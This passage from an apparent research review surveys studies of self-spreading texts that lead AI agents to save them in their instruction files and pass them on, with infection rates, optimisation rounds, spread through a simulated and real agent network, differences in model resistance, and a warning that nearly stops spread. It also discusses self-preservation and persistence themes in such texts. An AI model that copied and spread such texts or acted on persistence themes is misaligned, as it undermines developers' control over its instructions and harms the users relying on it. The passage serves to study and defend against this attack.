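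The usual remedy for the loss of rare examples is to keep adding human data. Without it, more generations of distillation leave fewer variants for selection to act on. A tendency towards self-preservation would be among the first to disappear if it were rare, but it could become more common if it were already common.

### Short texts passed between agents

Text has much shorter generations than weights do. Many AI agents keep notes and instructions in files, so a text that leads an agent to save it and pass it on can outlast any single conversation. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such texts spread.

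In their main experiment, two agents could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then erased the conversation but kept the agents' files. An agent counted as infected if its files contained the text's message and directions likely to make the agent spread the text further. Each newly infected agent then met others that had never seen the text.

The first carrier infected 61 percent of the agents it met. Later carriers succeeded 55 percent of the time if the text was in the file that gives them instructions at the start of each session, but only 17 percent if it was in another file. At 55 percent, a text spreads if each carrier meets at least two new agents. If each met ten, one carrier would lead to about 5,000 new ones in the fifth generation. If agents met once an hour, the text could go through 24 generations a day, more than three times as many as Lenski's bacteria.

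These rates apply to texts the researchers had already optimised. A language model read records of earlier attempts and proposed improvements. The researchers kept the three best texts in each round, usually for up to 14 rounds. This is directed variation, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often a contagious text would arise by accident.

Agents copied only some texts accurately. The most successful texts contained instructions to copy them word for word, and their infection rates stayed roughly constant from one agent to the next. Other texts changed as agents paraphrased them or combined them with existing instructions. One text that promoted American dominance ended up describing the agents' dependence on their software. It kept spreading after it lost its political message, much as Hintze's models kept copying themselves while their stories and facts decayed.

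Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for natural selection by following four texts through 20 successive rounds of infection, with 20 meetings in each round. All four survived. Two accumulated changes, while most surviving copies of the other two were identical to the original. The researchers then compared some of the final versions with the originals, using 50 meetings for each, and a few spread better. The successful changes included gentler wording.

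This is the most direct evidence that copying between AI systems can produce adaptation, but it is limited. With 50 meetings and an infection rate near 55 percent, chance commonly shifts the result by about seven percentage points, so the best of several versions probably did well partly by luck. The researchers also erased all the agents' other files after each round, which removed competing information. Agents that understood the text edited it, so the changes were not blind.

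The same study gives a clue about where self-preservation might come from. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 99 percent of the texts that spread well. They also appeared in 96 percent of the texts the language model wrote before any selection, but in only 53 percent when the researchers removed wording from the request that might suggest them. Most of the pattern therefore came from the model and the request, which supplied the variation. Selection may have strengthened it, since harmful texts usually spread less well without this and several other recurring themes.

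### Why such texts rarely spread far

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass these texts on even when the researchers put them in its instructions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so ability alone does not predict resistance. Harmful texts generally spread less well than harmless ones. Agents with work to do often failed to pass the text on.

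A short warning about self-spreading ideas almost completely stopped the texts from spreading. The researchers tried to overcome it with more than 150 new texts over 15 rounds, but none spread beyond one agent. Developers can give the warning to every agent at once. The researchers ran this test only on Claude Haiku 4.5 and do not rule out that a more sophisticated text could succeed.

A text can spread quickly through a small group without passing through many generations, because it runs out of new hosts. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an attack reached between 60 and 100 percent of the agents in simulated groups of 30, but the longest chains were only eight infections long. The pace depended mainly on how often agents exchanged material.

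Spreading through a social network proved harder. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no text that could spread from one agent's post to a second agent by persuasion alone. Infected agents wrote diluted versions of the text, and other posts competed for attention.

They also searched about 700,000 real Moltbook posts, after removing a large spam campaign, and identified about 2,000 that seemed designed to spread themselves. In nearly every case, a few accounts had written most of the copies, and the copying ended soon after those accounts stopped posting them. One text, which promoted a mock religion, kept circulating a little longer, but human users may have helped spread it. The search relied on keywords and a language model, so it could have missed subtler texts.

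Evidence from ordinary chatbot use is mostly anecdotal. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez described "parasitic" chatbot personas that talk about persisting and spreading. Individual cases show that chatbots produce such text, but not how often people or models copy it or how many generations it lasts.

Text that agents copy does not change their weights, and deleting it from their files ends its influence on them. It could last longer if it entered the training data of a later model, a possibility that Papadopoulos and colleagues mention but do not test. The text would have to remain in the data after developers filtered it and compete with trillions of other tokens, and its next generation would begin only when the developers trained a new model.
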